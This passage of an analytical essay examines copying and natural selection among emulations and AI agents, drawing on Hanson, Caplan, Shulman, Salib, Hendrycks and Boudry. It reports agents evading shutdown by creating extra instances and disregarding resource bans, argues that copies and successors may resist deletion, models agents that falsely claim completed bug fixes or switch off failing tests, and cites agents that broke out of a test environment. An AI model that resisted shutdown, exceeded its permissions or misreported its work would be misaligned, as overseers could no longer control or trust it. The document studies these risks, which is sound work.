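Caplan also objects to the assumption that ems would be paid. In another Econlib post (2016), he argues that people would initially control which brains they copied and the conditions the copies woke in. Without moral or legal barriers, owners would consider only their own profit. In his view, the only self-interested reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do, and copying would solve that problem. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieved, and demand the same from the rest. Choosing docile people to scan would make this easier, and he writes in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them.

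Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that slavery has been rare in history and that neither slavery nor docility is especially productive today. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that none of the dozens of productivity articles he had read identified robot-like workers or tortured slaves as the best at modern jobs. Caplan answers in another Econlib (2016) post that this research studies workers who are free to quit. He had earlier cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of execution.

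Hanson then reviewed the research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought the review was too quick and some of its statements were wrong. Caplan is right that we can learn little about workers who can't leave from evidence about free workers, but one Soviet example is also weak support for a prediction about a whole economy.

Ownership makes little difference to the wage, because competing owners would also add copies until the wage fell to the running cost. Hanson therefore says low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Ownership does matter if paid ems would refuse to work for only the running cost. In the land model, there would be about 1,100 ems if they required a wage of 0.15. An owner whose ems worked for 0.1 could undercut them, and the population would rise to 2,500. The coding agent, which is unpaid, is already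 in the position Caplan describes.

Whether ems were paid or enslaved would matter enormously to them, since a paid em might have leisure, savings and some say over its work, while a slave might have none of these. But Caplan reports in *What the Future Holds* that he and Hanson came to agree almost completely on the economics: intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only subsistence, while people would consume well above their own subsistence level.

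### Living on property

People would need income from something other than work to live well in such an economy. Hanson expects owners of shares and land to do well, because their investments would grow with the economy and even modest savings would soon be worth a lot. In *The Age of Em*, he predicts that people's total wealth would rise quickly while their share of all wealth fell. He advises people to acquire assets besides their ability to earn wages, and in 1994 he suggested that they might sell part of their future wages to pay for them.

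This depends on people keeping what they own. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whose property the rest of society rarely takes. According to the passage Caplan quotes, ems might hesitate to rob people because ems and people would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replies that ems might live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, people would have about a 40% chance of losing their property that year. The calculation assumes that the chance of seizure is independent in each generation, but a habit of respecting property might last across generations. Caplan himself expects ems to be too docile to rebel.

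People without property would need transfers. Hanson argues that governments should tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to people who lose out, instead of banning copying. He notes that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. Korinek lists three policies: a regular income that covers people's subsistence, property rights reserved for people, and steering technology to help them. An equal payment to every agent would be harder to sustain, because anyone could collect more money by making copies unless the law limited their number.

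The government's choice of what to tax also affects output and growth. In the land model with a running cost of 0.1, a tax of 0.025 on each copy would raise 40, but it would reduce the number of copies from 2,500 to 1,600 and output from 500 to 400. A 16% tax on the landowners' income would also raise 40, but output would stay at 500 because the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land. In the economy where factory owners reinvest all their income, however, a 16% tax on that income would slow growth from 25% a year to 21%.

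## Whether agents would choose to copy themselves

In most of the models so far, an operator or a lender makes copies because they bring in money, and the agent's own wishes make little difference. An agent that controlled some money and computing power could decide for itself whether to make copies. It might do so even if it didn't want copies for their own sake, because a copy could help with its other goals.

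### An extra worker with the same goal

AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the standard example of a machine that makes paper clips. It can't make any more once somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. The same reasoning applies to copying. An agent that wants to fix as many bugs as possible could fix about twice as many with a copy that shares this goal, and the copy could carry on if somebody shut the original down.

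The argument depends on the copy keeping the goal. Let *B* be the benefit from a loyal copy, *L* the loss from a copy that diverges and works against the original's goal, *c* the cost of making and running the copy, and *q* the chance that it diverges. All the amounts measure how far the original's goal advances or suffers. Copying pays when

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L* − *c* > 0, which means *q* < (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *L*).

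Suppose copying has a cost of 20, and the copy brings the agent a benefit of 100 if it doesn't diverge and a loss of 300 if it does. The agent can then expect a net gain only if the chance of divergence is below 20%. At 10% the expected net gain is 40, and at 30% the expected net loss is 40.

The threshold would rise only to 25% if copying and running were free, but to 80% if a copy that diverged merely stopped helping and did no harm. The harm a copy might do should therefore matter more to an agent deciding whether to copy itself than the cost of a server.

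The benefit of each new copy also falls as the most useful work runs out. If the next copy would add only 40, the agent should make it only if the chance of divergence is below about 6%, and a copy that adds less than 20 is never worth making. An agent with a modest goal may still make many copies. Salib mentions an AI that has to clean a single room and uses up huge resources rechecking its work. An agent that valued every small gain in certainty could keep finding uses for more copies.

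A copy may also change more over a year with different customers than over an afternoon's work. If the chance of divergence were 2% over a week and 30% over a year, the agent in the example might copy itself for a short job but not make a permanent copy.

### Sharing income and facing deletion

The condition assumes that the agent cares about an outcome in the world, not about who causes it. An agent that cares about its own wealth or survival would judge the same copy differently.

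Suppose a self-owning agent earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. If it makes a copy, the two compete for some of the same customers and earn $16 an hour between them. After running costs, they have $12 left instead of $8, but each has only $6. An agent raising money for malaria research would make the copy, but one that wanted the money for itself would refuse unless the copy handed over more than $2 an hour.

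An agent that wanted only to survive might prefer a backup. A stored file costs almost nothing to keep and doesn't compete for customers.

| What the agent cares about | A copy that takes half the joint income | A copy that faces deletion after one task |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome in the world | Worth making if the two achieve more together | Worth making if the task justifies the cost, and the copy agrees |
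| Its own wealth | Not worth making if each ends up poorer | Worth making if the original keeps the fee, but the copy gains nothing |
| Its own survival, counting only itself | Not worth making if the lost income puts it at risk | Acceptable to the original, but the copy has a reason to escape |
| The survival of at least one copy | Useful as insurance | Acceptable to both if another copy remains |

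Copying itself creates a problem for a selfish agent, because an exact copy would be equally selfish, but on its own behalf. The copy would therefore not want to serve as a disposable assistant, even if the original made it for that purpose.

Hanson expects ems to avoid this problem by taking a relaxed view of deletion. In *The Age of Em*, he expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task. His 1994 essay compares ending such a copy to forgetting a party because of drink, because the em loses only its experiences since the last copy. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes him as saying that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss", but its reviewer sounds unconvinced.

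Hanson's main reason is that moral attitudes adapt to economic pressure. In *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that the public accepts therapy that ends a patient's multiple personalities, although each seems to have its own beliefs and memories. He expects groups of ems to adopt whatever attitude to ending copies makes the group most productive. The comparison is loose, because therapists usually aim to merge the personalities, which can preserve memories that deleting a copy would destroy.

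### Why a few willing originals are enough

Most people might refuse to let anyone make disposable copies of them. Hanson's argument about contract lawyers suggests that their refusal would have little effect on the population, because the few who accept can supply the whole market.

Suppose that of a thousand people with emulations, only two accept copying on these terms. After nineteen doublings, those two have become just over a million workers. If the other 998 never copy themselves, the share of the population that accepts disposable copying rises from 0.2% to about 99.9%.

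Lenders would speed this up. Hanson expects them to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", since those people's copies would be most likely to repay their loans. Caplan uses the same logic on Econlib to argue that the docile ems he expects would mostly be humble workaholics with little personal life.

The few workers willing to copy themselves must also be able to do the work or learn it, and the law must allow the copying. Under those conditions, the attitude of the most willing capable worker matters far more than the average attitude. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes that AI agents will restrain themselves. If nine models decline to copy themselves but a tenth, equally skilled, is willing, the tenth can run copies of itself on whatever computing power it can get.

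### Groups that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that groups of copies that accept deletion for a shared purpose could outcompete everyone else. He calls such a group a superorganism, which he defines as a set of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims.

Members might accept deletion for different reasons. Some people already think having a sufficiently similar successor is as good as surviving. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't cover a copy that dies while its siblings live, which is closer to the case here. Other members might think deletion is death and accept it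 anyway, as soldiers do for their country.

The economic advantage comes from being able to delete copies freely. A group could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. No worker would be tired or bored, and Shulman thinks output could rise severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. The group could also teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

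Even a large productivity advantage need not make a superorganism's members rich. Suppose every emulation pays $2 an hour for hardware, a self-concerned one completes one job an hour, and a member of a superorganism completes three. Competition among superorganisms would push the price of a job down to about 67 cents, so their members would earn just enough to pay for their hardware. A self-concerned emulation would earn only 67 cents an hour and could not pay for its hardware. Shulman notes that a modest advantage would be enough to price out self-concerned emulations when everyone is already close to subsistence.

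Copies from the same saved state also start with the same loyalties. The group can test that state thoroughly and delete each copy before its values have time to drift. This keeps *q* low in the copying condition. It would also let the group agree to limit its numbers, and so recover what it spent on training without relying on courts to stop unauthorised copying.

Shulman extends the argument to war. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose hardware and copies that it could replace. He concludes that competition in markets and between countries would tend to produce a world of superorganisms unless a global authority prevented it.

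In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that contracts could provide most of these gains. An em can agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. He also thinks shared values are hard to maintain in a large group, because its parts adapt to different circumstances. If every copy lasts only briefly and then reverts to one central version, the group loses much of what its members learn, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience. The version that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist.

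Hanson's reply works well where courts or hardware owners can enforce the contract. A copy that agreed to be deleted may later change its mind, and somebody then has to carry out the deletion. Shared loyalty is more valuable where nobody can enforce the contract, as in a war or a dispute between countries. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained em will cooperate somewhat more easily. He mainly disagrees that this would lead to groups the size of a civilisation.

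In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk from January 2010, Shulman made the argument about intelligent programs in general. Some of it describes how language models are used now. An operator can start an instance for one repair and end it afterwards without needing its consent. The gain from a fresh start is probably smaller than for an emulation, because a language model doesn't get tired, though a new instance does begin without the accumulated text of a long session. Loyalty to a group would matter more if instances could resist deletion.

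### When the copy becomes a rival

Salib argues that an AI should be wary of building a more capable successor, for the same reasons that people should be wary of building a more capable AI. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically. The argument requires only that an AI act as though it had goals and beliefs.

In his simplest example, a paper-clip AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. Giving both systems the goal of making paper clips may not help. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor gains by eliminating its creator, because the creator is using metal that the successor could use.

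An AI and its successor can end up with different goals even if both are rewarded by the same measure of success. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it made paper clips. Its successor might find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal.

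Salib cites an experiment in which an AI pursued a different goal from the one researchers had rewarded. They trained it to open chests, each of which required a key, in an environment with more chests than keys. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

An AI couldn't easily write its learned goal into a successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. The successor might therefore end up with different goals, and an AI that retrained itself instead of building a second system would run the same risk. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib argues that an AI whose values had shifted would not want to change back, because it would be protecting its new goals.

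Exact copying avoids much of this difficulty, since duplicating the weights duplicates the goals without anyone needing to read them. Salib accepts this but still has two worries. The first is that large groups can behave in ways that no member intended, as companies and governments do. The second is that an AI's goal may refer to the AI itself. If the goal is to maximise the metal that *this* AI bends, a copy will aim to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and will compete with the original.

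| Risk to the original | Exact copy | Modified successor |
|---|---|---|
| It starts with different goals | No | Yes, because training can change them |
| It wants success for itself | Yes, if the original's goal refers to itself | Yes, for the same reason |
| Experience changes its goals later | Yes, and more so the longer it runs | Yes |
| It is too capable for the original to stop | Not at first, though a group of copies might be | Yes |

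Salib thinks self-referential goals will be the default, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. That is plausible but far from certain. If the AI does all the work in training, it behaves the same whether its goal is "get this repaired" or "be the one who repairs this", so the reward doesn't determine which goal it learns. A copy would be a rival only if the AI had learned the second goal.

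A successor can also be worth much more than a copy. Suppose it would bring a benefit of 1,000 if loyal and a loss of 9,000 if not, and costs 200 to build. The agent should build it only if the chance of divergence is below 8%, compared with 20% for the exact copy in the earlier example. An agent could therefore have good reason to copy itself many times and still refuse to build an improved version.

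If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view of improvement, arguing that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. This explains why *B* is large but has little bearing on *q*. Salib answers that recognising the danger is easier than improving an AI, which is in turn easier than making sure it keeps its goals. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to pause until they had worked out how to preserve their goals.

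An AI might still find ways to improve itself without changing its goals, such as running faster on better hardware, which Salib considers relatively low-risk. He suggests that this might require building a chip factory, which people would notice, but renting more chips would often be enough. His prediction also covers only what AIs would choose, and developers can build a successor regardless of what the current model would choose.

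### What language-model agents do under pressure

These arguments concern agents with stable goals, and it isn't obvious that today's agents have them. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents would copy themselves without being told to. They tested 21 models, the newest from May 2025, counting three models twice because they ran each with and without extended reasoning. Each model had ten trials in each of two scenarios on Kubernetes, software that manages many instances of a program across a group of servers.

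In the overload scenario, the agent was running a service whose response time had risen from 50 to 150 milliseconds. It was told to take "appropriate measures" to make the service healthy again, and three instances were enough to do this. In the shutdown scenario, an automated process kept removing instances to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service continuously available. Zhang and colleagues counted this task as complete only if the agent escaped by setting up a separate group of instances that the process wasn't shrinking.

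They measured how often an agent made at least one copy and how often it made more copies than the task required (the overuse rate). They combined these two rates with the number of copies into a risk score, which is high only for a model that both succeeds at copying and makes more copies than needed.

| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdown: made a copy | Shutdown: made too many |
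|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test of whether agents can copy themselves does not measure whether they make too many copies. Under overload, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every trial, so they would get the same score on such a test. However, Claude stopped at three instances each time, which was a reasonable number, while Qwen always made more.

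Their positions reversed in the shutdown scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine out of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Each model's tendency to make too many copies therefore varies with the scenario and can't be judged from just one.

Zhang and colleagues report that over half the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying, but they don't explain how they counted them. In at least one of the two scenarios, 14 of the 21 models made too many copies in at least half their trials. Only seven did so under overload, and only eight under threat of shutdown.

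Extended reasoning seemed to reduce overuse in the overload scenario, from 70% to 50% for Qwen3-8B and from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-32B, a difference of two trials in each case. In one run with extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B added an instance, found that the service was still overloaded, reasoned that the new instance might not be ready yet, and checked. Without extended reasoning, it tended to add more instances immediately, which may explain the difference.

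In a variation of the overload scenario, the instructions forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which the agent copied itself fell from 90% to 20% for o4-mini and from 100% to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still copied itself in 90% of trials. According to the text of the paper, the Claude models stopped entirely, but the table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial.

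### A motive or a response to the task

Nobody told these agents to copy themselves, but the task strongly encouraged it. Adding instances is the usual way to fix an overloaded service. The agents could read an operations manual, and one log shows an agent opening a file called "scale_command.sh". In the shutdown scenario, the instructions described continuous availability as the agent's "primary mission". An agent with no interest in its own survival could have made copies of any program it had to keep running.

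Some of the excess seems to come from confusion. In one run, Qwen3-8B picked the first service on a list, which was the wrong one, and raised it to five instances, then ten. An agent that wanted more copies of itself would have gained nothing from that. In another run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement for its service, saw that the old one was still shrinking, and created a second replacement that it didn't need.

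The best test of a motive was a further variation that kept the ban on using resources and warned the agent that it would be shut down and replaced by another if it failed. o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, up from two, while the three other models tested this way copied themselves no more often than before. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial could easily be chance.

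For the closed models, including Claude and GPT-4o, a new replica contained only the agent's program and settings, while the model stayed on its developer's servers. The open models had to copy their weights as well.

The results are good evidence that agents with permission to add instances may add far too many, but weak evidence that they want to copy themselves. A better test of motive would separate the agent's survival from the success of its task. Researchers could, for example, let the agent hand the service to a different model that would run it equally well. An agent that cared only about the service would have no reason to prefer a copy of itself. If the agent kept choosing the copy, even when this made the service somewhat worse, it would be much harder to explain that choice as a response to its instructions.

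## Natural selection among copied agents

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed in how many copies they made. If nobody removed the extra copies, a model that made ten would soon outnumber one that stopped at three, whether or not either had a goal of multiplying. Biologists call this natural selection, and competition between firms has a similar effect when operators keep the agents that earn money and drop the others.

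In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential statement of what natural selection requires. His three conditions, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, don't require genes or even living things. Individuals in a population must differ from one another, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

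### Variation and heredity in software

Suppose the bug-fixing firm tells some of its instances to write a test before each repair and doesn't tell the others. The two groups differ, and each new instance starts with its parent's instructions. If the first group earns more and the firm therefore starts more instances of that kind, the population meets all three conditions without any change in the weights.

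| Part of the agent | Where differences come from | How a descendant inherits them | Why some versions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer trains the model further or merges it with another | Somebody copies the file | Operators prefer models that do more work per dollar |
| Instructions | A person or another model rewrites them | The operator loads the same text into new instances | Instances with better instructions finish more repairs |
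| Surrounding code, tools and memory | Programmers or agents edit the tools, and notes accumulate with use | The new instance starts with the edited tools and saved notes | Operators keep the arrangement that passes more tests |

Rana and Singh propose checking an agent system for five properties before deciding whether it can evolve: it can start new instances, its changes persist, something keeps producing changes, some pressure favours certain versions, and it can act on the outside world through a browser, a command line or rented servers. Lewontin's conditions don't require the last property, but without it an agent could hardly find a machine to run its copies.

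Exact copying alone makes a population of agents larger but doesn't make it evolve. If a firm runs a thousand exact copies of one agent, some will earn more because they happen to get easier bugs to fix. Copying those instances only produces more of the same agent, because the copies don't inherit their luck.

Living things get some of their variation from mistakes in copying DNA. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one error in ten billion base pairs for organisms such as plants and animals. At the same rate per bit, each copy of a one-terabyte weight file would contain about 800 wrong bits, but routine file-transfer checks catch even one. Almost all useful variation in software therefore comes from changes that a person or a program makes on purpose.

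Inheritance in software also doesn't have to pass from parent to child. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) counts imitation as a form of inheritance and gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome took users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same technology as Chrome. Boudry and Friederich think so much borrowing between lineages makes natural selection a less useful description, because a good design can spread without its original owner's products multiplying.

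### How quickly a faster-growing variant takes over

The replicator equation describes how a variant's share of the population changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*r* − *r̄*).

Here *x* is the variant's share, *r* is its growth rate and *r̄* is the average growth rate of the whole population. The variant's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. In a population of exact copies, *r* always equals *r̄*, so shares stay constant and only the population's size changes.

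For growth in monthly steps, the equation becomes

*x*(next month) = *x*(now) × *w* / *w̄*,

where *w* is the factor by which the variant multiplies in a month and *w̄* is the average factor. Suppose a new variant grows 20% a month, the existing one grows 10%, and the new one starts at 1% of the population. The average factor is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.101, so after one month the new variant's share is 0.01 × 1.2 / 1.101, or about 1.09%.

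The ratio of new agents to old ones rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each month. It starts at 1 to 99, so the new variant reaches half the population when

(1.2/1.1)^*t* = 99,

which takes about 53 months.

| Month | New variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 36 | 19% |
| 53 | 50% |
| 72 | 84% |
| 106 | 99% |

Over the first 53 months, the number of old agents also grows about 156-fold, so a firm that counted only its old agents would not notice that their share was falling. If the chips could run only a million agents and were already running that many, the shares would change in the same way, but the number of old agents would fall from 990,000 to about 496,000.

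A smaller advantage takes much longer to matter. If the new variant grew 11% a month instead of 20%, it would need 42 years to reach half the population. Generation length matters just as much. If the rates of 20% and 10% applied to a day instead of a month, the new variant would reach half in less than two months.

As the faster variant spreads, the population's average growth rate rises from 10.1% towards 20% a month. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness rises in this way as long as no mutations occur. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses this result as one of its starting points. The equation doesn't explain where new variants come from, or why one grows faster than another. According to the paper, people will probably decide at first which AI lineages get computing power, in which case people largely determine *r*.

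### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that people will lose much of this influence. He expects competition to make natural selection a stronger force in AI development than developers' intentions, and he thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He expects the loss of influence to be gradual. Firms check their agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save money. They give the agents vaguer goals, then access to bank accounts, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that don't, and armed forces face similar pressure from rival states.

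Variation comes from the different goals and limits that users set. One firm might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and occasionally one more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. Similarly, an agent that persuades its overseers that an off-switch makes it less reliable will probably run for longer than one that doesn't.

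Among animals, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where the recipient can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will protect people, since agents more capable than us may eventually have little need of our help. He also thinks a few careful developers wouldn't be enough, because less careful ones would build agents that outcompete theirs. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

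Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, an agent that takes over somebody's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word to AIs that help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to interpret. People lose some control in that case, but the AI may have no tendency to lie or resist shutdown. Examples of selfishness in this broad sense are therefore weak evidence that selection will produce agents that lie, hoard resources or fight for survival.

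Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject selfishness as the explanation for the danger of evolutionary AI in *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, cited in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). An agent can do harm without being selfish in the narrower sense. If the bug-fixing firm copies whichever variants close the most bug reports, it may end up with agents that close reports by switching off the tests that failed. Such an agent might accept deletion without resisting, but the software of the firm's customers would still get worse.

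### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of explicit models. One of the two assumptions he wanted in a model is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doubted that everyone wants ruthless employees and said he doesn't want them himself.

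People can also offer AIs the kind of contracts that economists study in principal-agent theory, where one party pays another to act for it but can't observe everything the other does. If the AIs don't mind risk, such contracts might produce the best possible result for people. If they dislike risk, they will work less than they should but may still do a fair amount. If they do nothing useful, people will stop investing in them.

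Contracts of this sort don't fit the coding agent well because it isn't paid. The firm can reward it only by copying it and punish it only by changing or deleting it, so the contract becomes another form of the first assumption.

The first assumption is reasonable, but people can be pleased by agents that don't serve them well. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. Suppose an honest agent fixes 80 bugs out of 100 and reports that it failed on the other 20. A bluffing agent fixes 75 and claims to have fixed all 100. If customers discover a share *d* of the false claims, they will approve

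75 + 25 × (1 − *d*)

of its repairs. When customers discover 60% of the false claims, they approve 85 of the bluffer's repairs and only 80 of the honest agent's, and a firm that copies agents in proportion to approval will gradually fill up with bluffers. The honest agent comes out ahead only if customers discover more than 80% of the false claims.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adapts a model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo to AI evolution. In the model, selection favours the inherited behaviour that gives a lineage the highest long-run growth in a risky environment. It can favour lineages that mix behaviour that benefits people with behaviour that benefits only the AI, because they grow faster than lineages with only one kind.

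Suppose a lineage can assign its copies to work for people or to gather resources for itself. In half of all years, the copies that work for people triple and the others halve. In the other years, the reverse happens. A lineage with only one kind of copy grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 every two years on average. A lineage that splits its copies equally between the two tasks each year grows by a factor of (3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75 a year, or about threefold every two years.

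*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also finds that selection favours no alignment at all below a minimum "targeting accuracy". This result and the bluffing example show that Cowen's first assumption isn't enough to prove Hendrycks wrong, though they don't prove Hendrycks right either. The outcome depends on how well people can tell which agents are helping them.

### The comparison with domestic animals

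Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks uses these minimal conditions to establish that natural selection will act on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides what reproduces. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but people have selected for meekness and obedience in many dog breeds, and have killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked them.

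Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and regain control of their reproduction "go feral", and blind selection starts to act on them again. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are clearly domesticated. OpenAI built GPT-5; it didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have strong reasons to remove traits such as deceitfulness when they find them.

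A breeder doesn't have to find every bad agent. Suppose the variant that grows 20% a month does so by cutting corners, while the honest one grows 10%. If operators catch and delete a share *d* of the corner-cutters each month, their number changes by a factor of

1.2 × (1 − *d*).

Corner-cutting agents grow more slowly than honest agents whenever their number multiplies by less than 1.1 a month, so operators need to catch only a little over 8% of them a month to keep them below that rate. If operators catch 20% a month, the number of corner-cutters falls by 4% a month.

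Boudry and Friederich note that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armed forces could select AI systems for how well they kill. Even selecting agents to please ordinary customers can do harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that developers select AI to be useful and submissive, and finds no reason for such a system to want to dominate people. But it also describes chatbots that confirmed users' delusions and encouraged people who went on to commit suicide.

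An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this seems to assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that in a Darwinian version, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The first objection is less convincing than the second, because a variant whose faults happen not to show up in tests will survive testing more often than one whose faults do, even if neither understands what a test is. Selection could therefore favour hidden faults from the start, and whether they built up would depend on how quickly developers improved their tests.

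Boudry and Friederich also question whether competition erodes safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and partly because of regulation. Security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would lower its standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings less well, but they think neither difference makes selection blind.

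The airline example works best where the customer is harmed by a failure. A passenger wants the plane to land safely, and the bug-fixing firm's customers want their own software to work. Those customers have less reason to care if the agent damages somebody else's systems, so consumer choice won't discourage that kind of failure without liability or regulation.

### Whether many breeders make an ecosystem

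The debate continued in PNAS in 2026, with *Evolvable AI* by Müller and colleagues in April, and Boudry's commentary and their reply in July. Müller and colleagues' breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral animals.

The two sides disagree about what happens when nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues object that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", as quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a fuller version of his commentary. They add that selection happens in stages. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past a filter, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack.

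Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and most dog breeds by making their own choices, often without much thought and with no central programme. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that one kind of AI, such as a selfish one, will win everywhere. If bad actors breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from their intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes partly from companies that designed them to be addictive.

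Some of this is a disagreement about words, because both sides accept that bad actors could breed harmful agents. But the number of breeders does affect how easily people can get rid of a lineage. A developer that keeps its weights private can stop running a dangerous variant, and that is the end of it unless somebody has stolen a copy. If a thousand operators hold the weights and each independently has a 0.5% chance of keeping the variant, the chance that at least one does is

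1 − 0.995^1000,

or more than 99%. The variant would almost certainly survive somewhere, although it would spread only if it also grew faster than its rivals. Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection. It does, however, share one important feature with an ecosystem, which is that no single person can end a lineage.

### Whether selecting for ability weakens control

Müller and colleagues worry about selecting AI for cognitive ability because they think people can control animals thanks to the gap in ability between them. Selecting cows for milk doesn't change that gap, but each more capable AI narrows the gap between people and AI. They also see a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how easily people can control it.

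Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and although they now play far better than any person, they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or a long history of blind selection.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the goals of an evolved animal, which are persistent and tied to its own survival, from the narrow targets that people give a program. He thinks language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are in. When developers notice such behaviour, they usually train the next model to do less of it, so deception lowers a model's chance of being copied.

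Chess programs are a limited test because they can only choose moves in a game. An agent with a command line and internet access has many more ways to get around a restriction, and it can use them just to complete a task. In reply to Boudry, one reader cited an incident in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did this without being bred for independence over thousands of generations, though the incident doesn't show that their ability gave them a wish to dominate.

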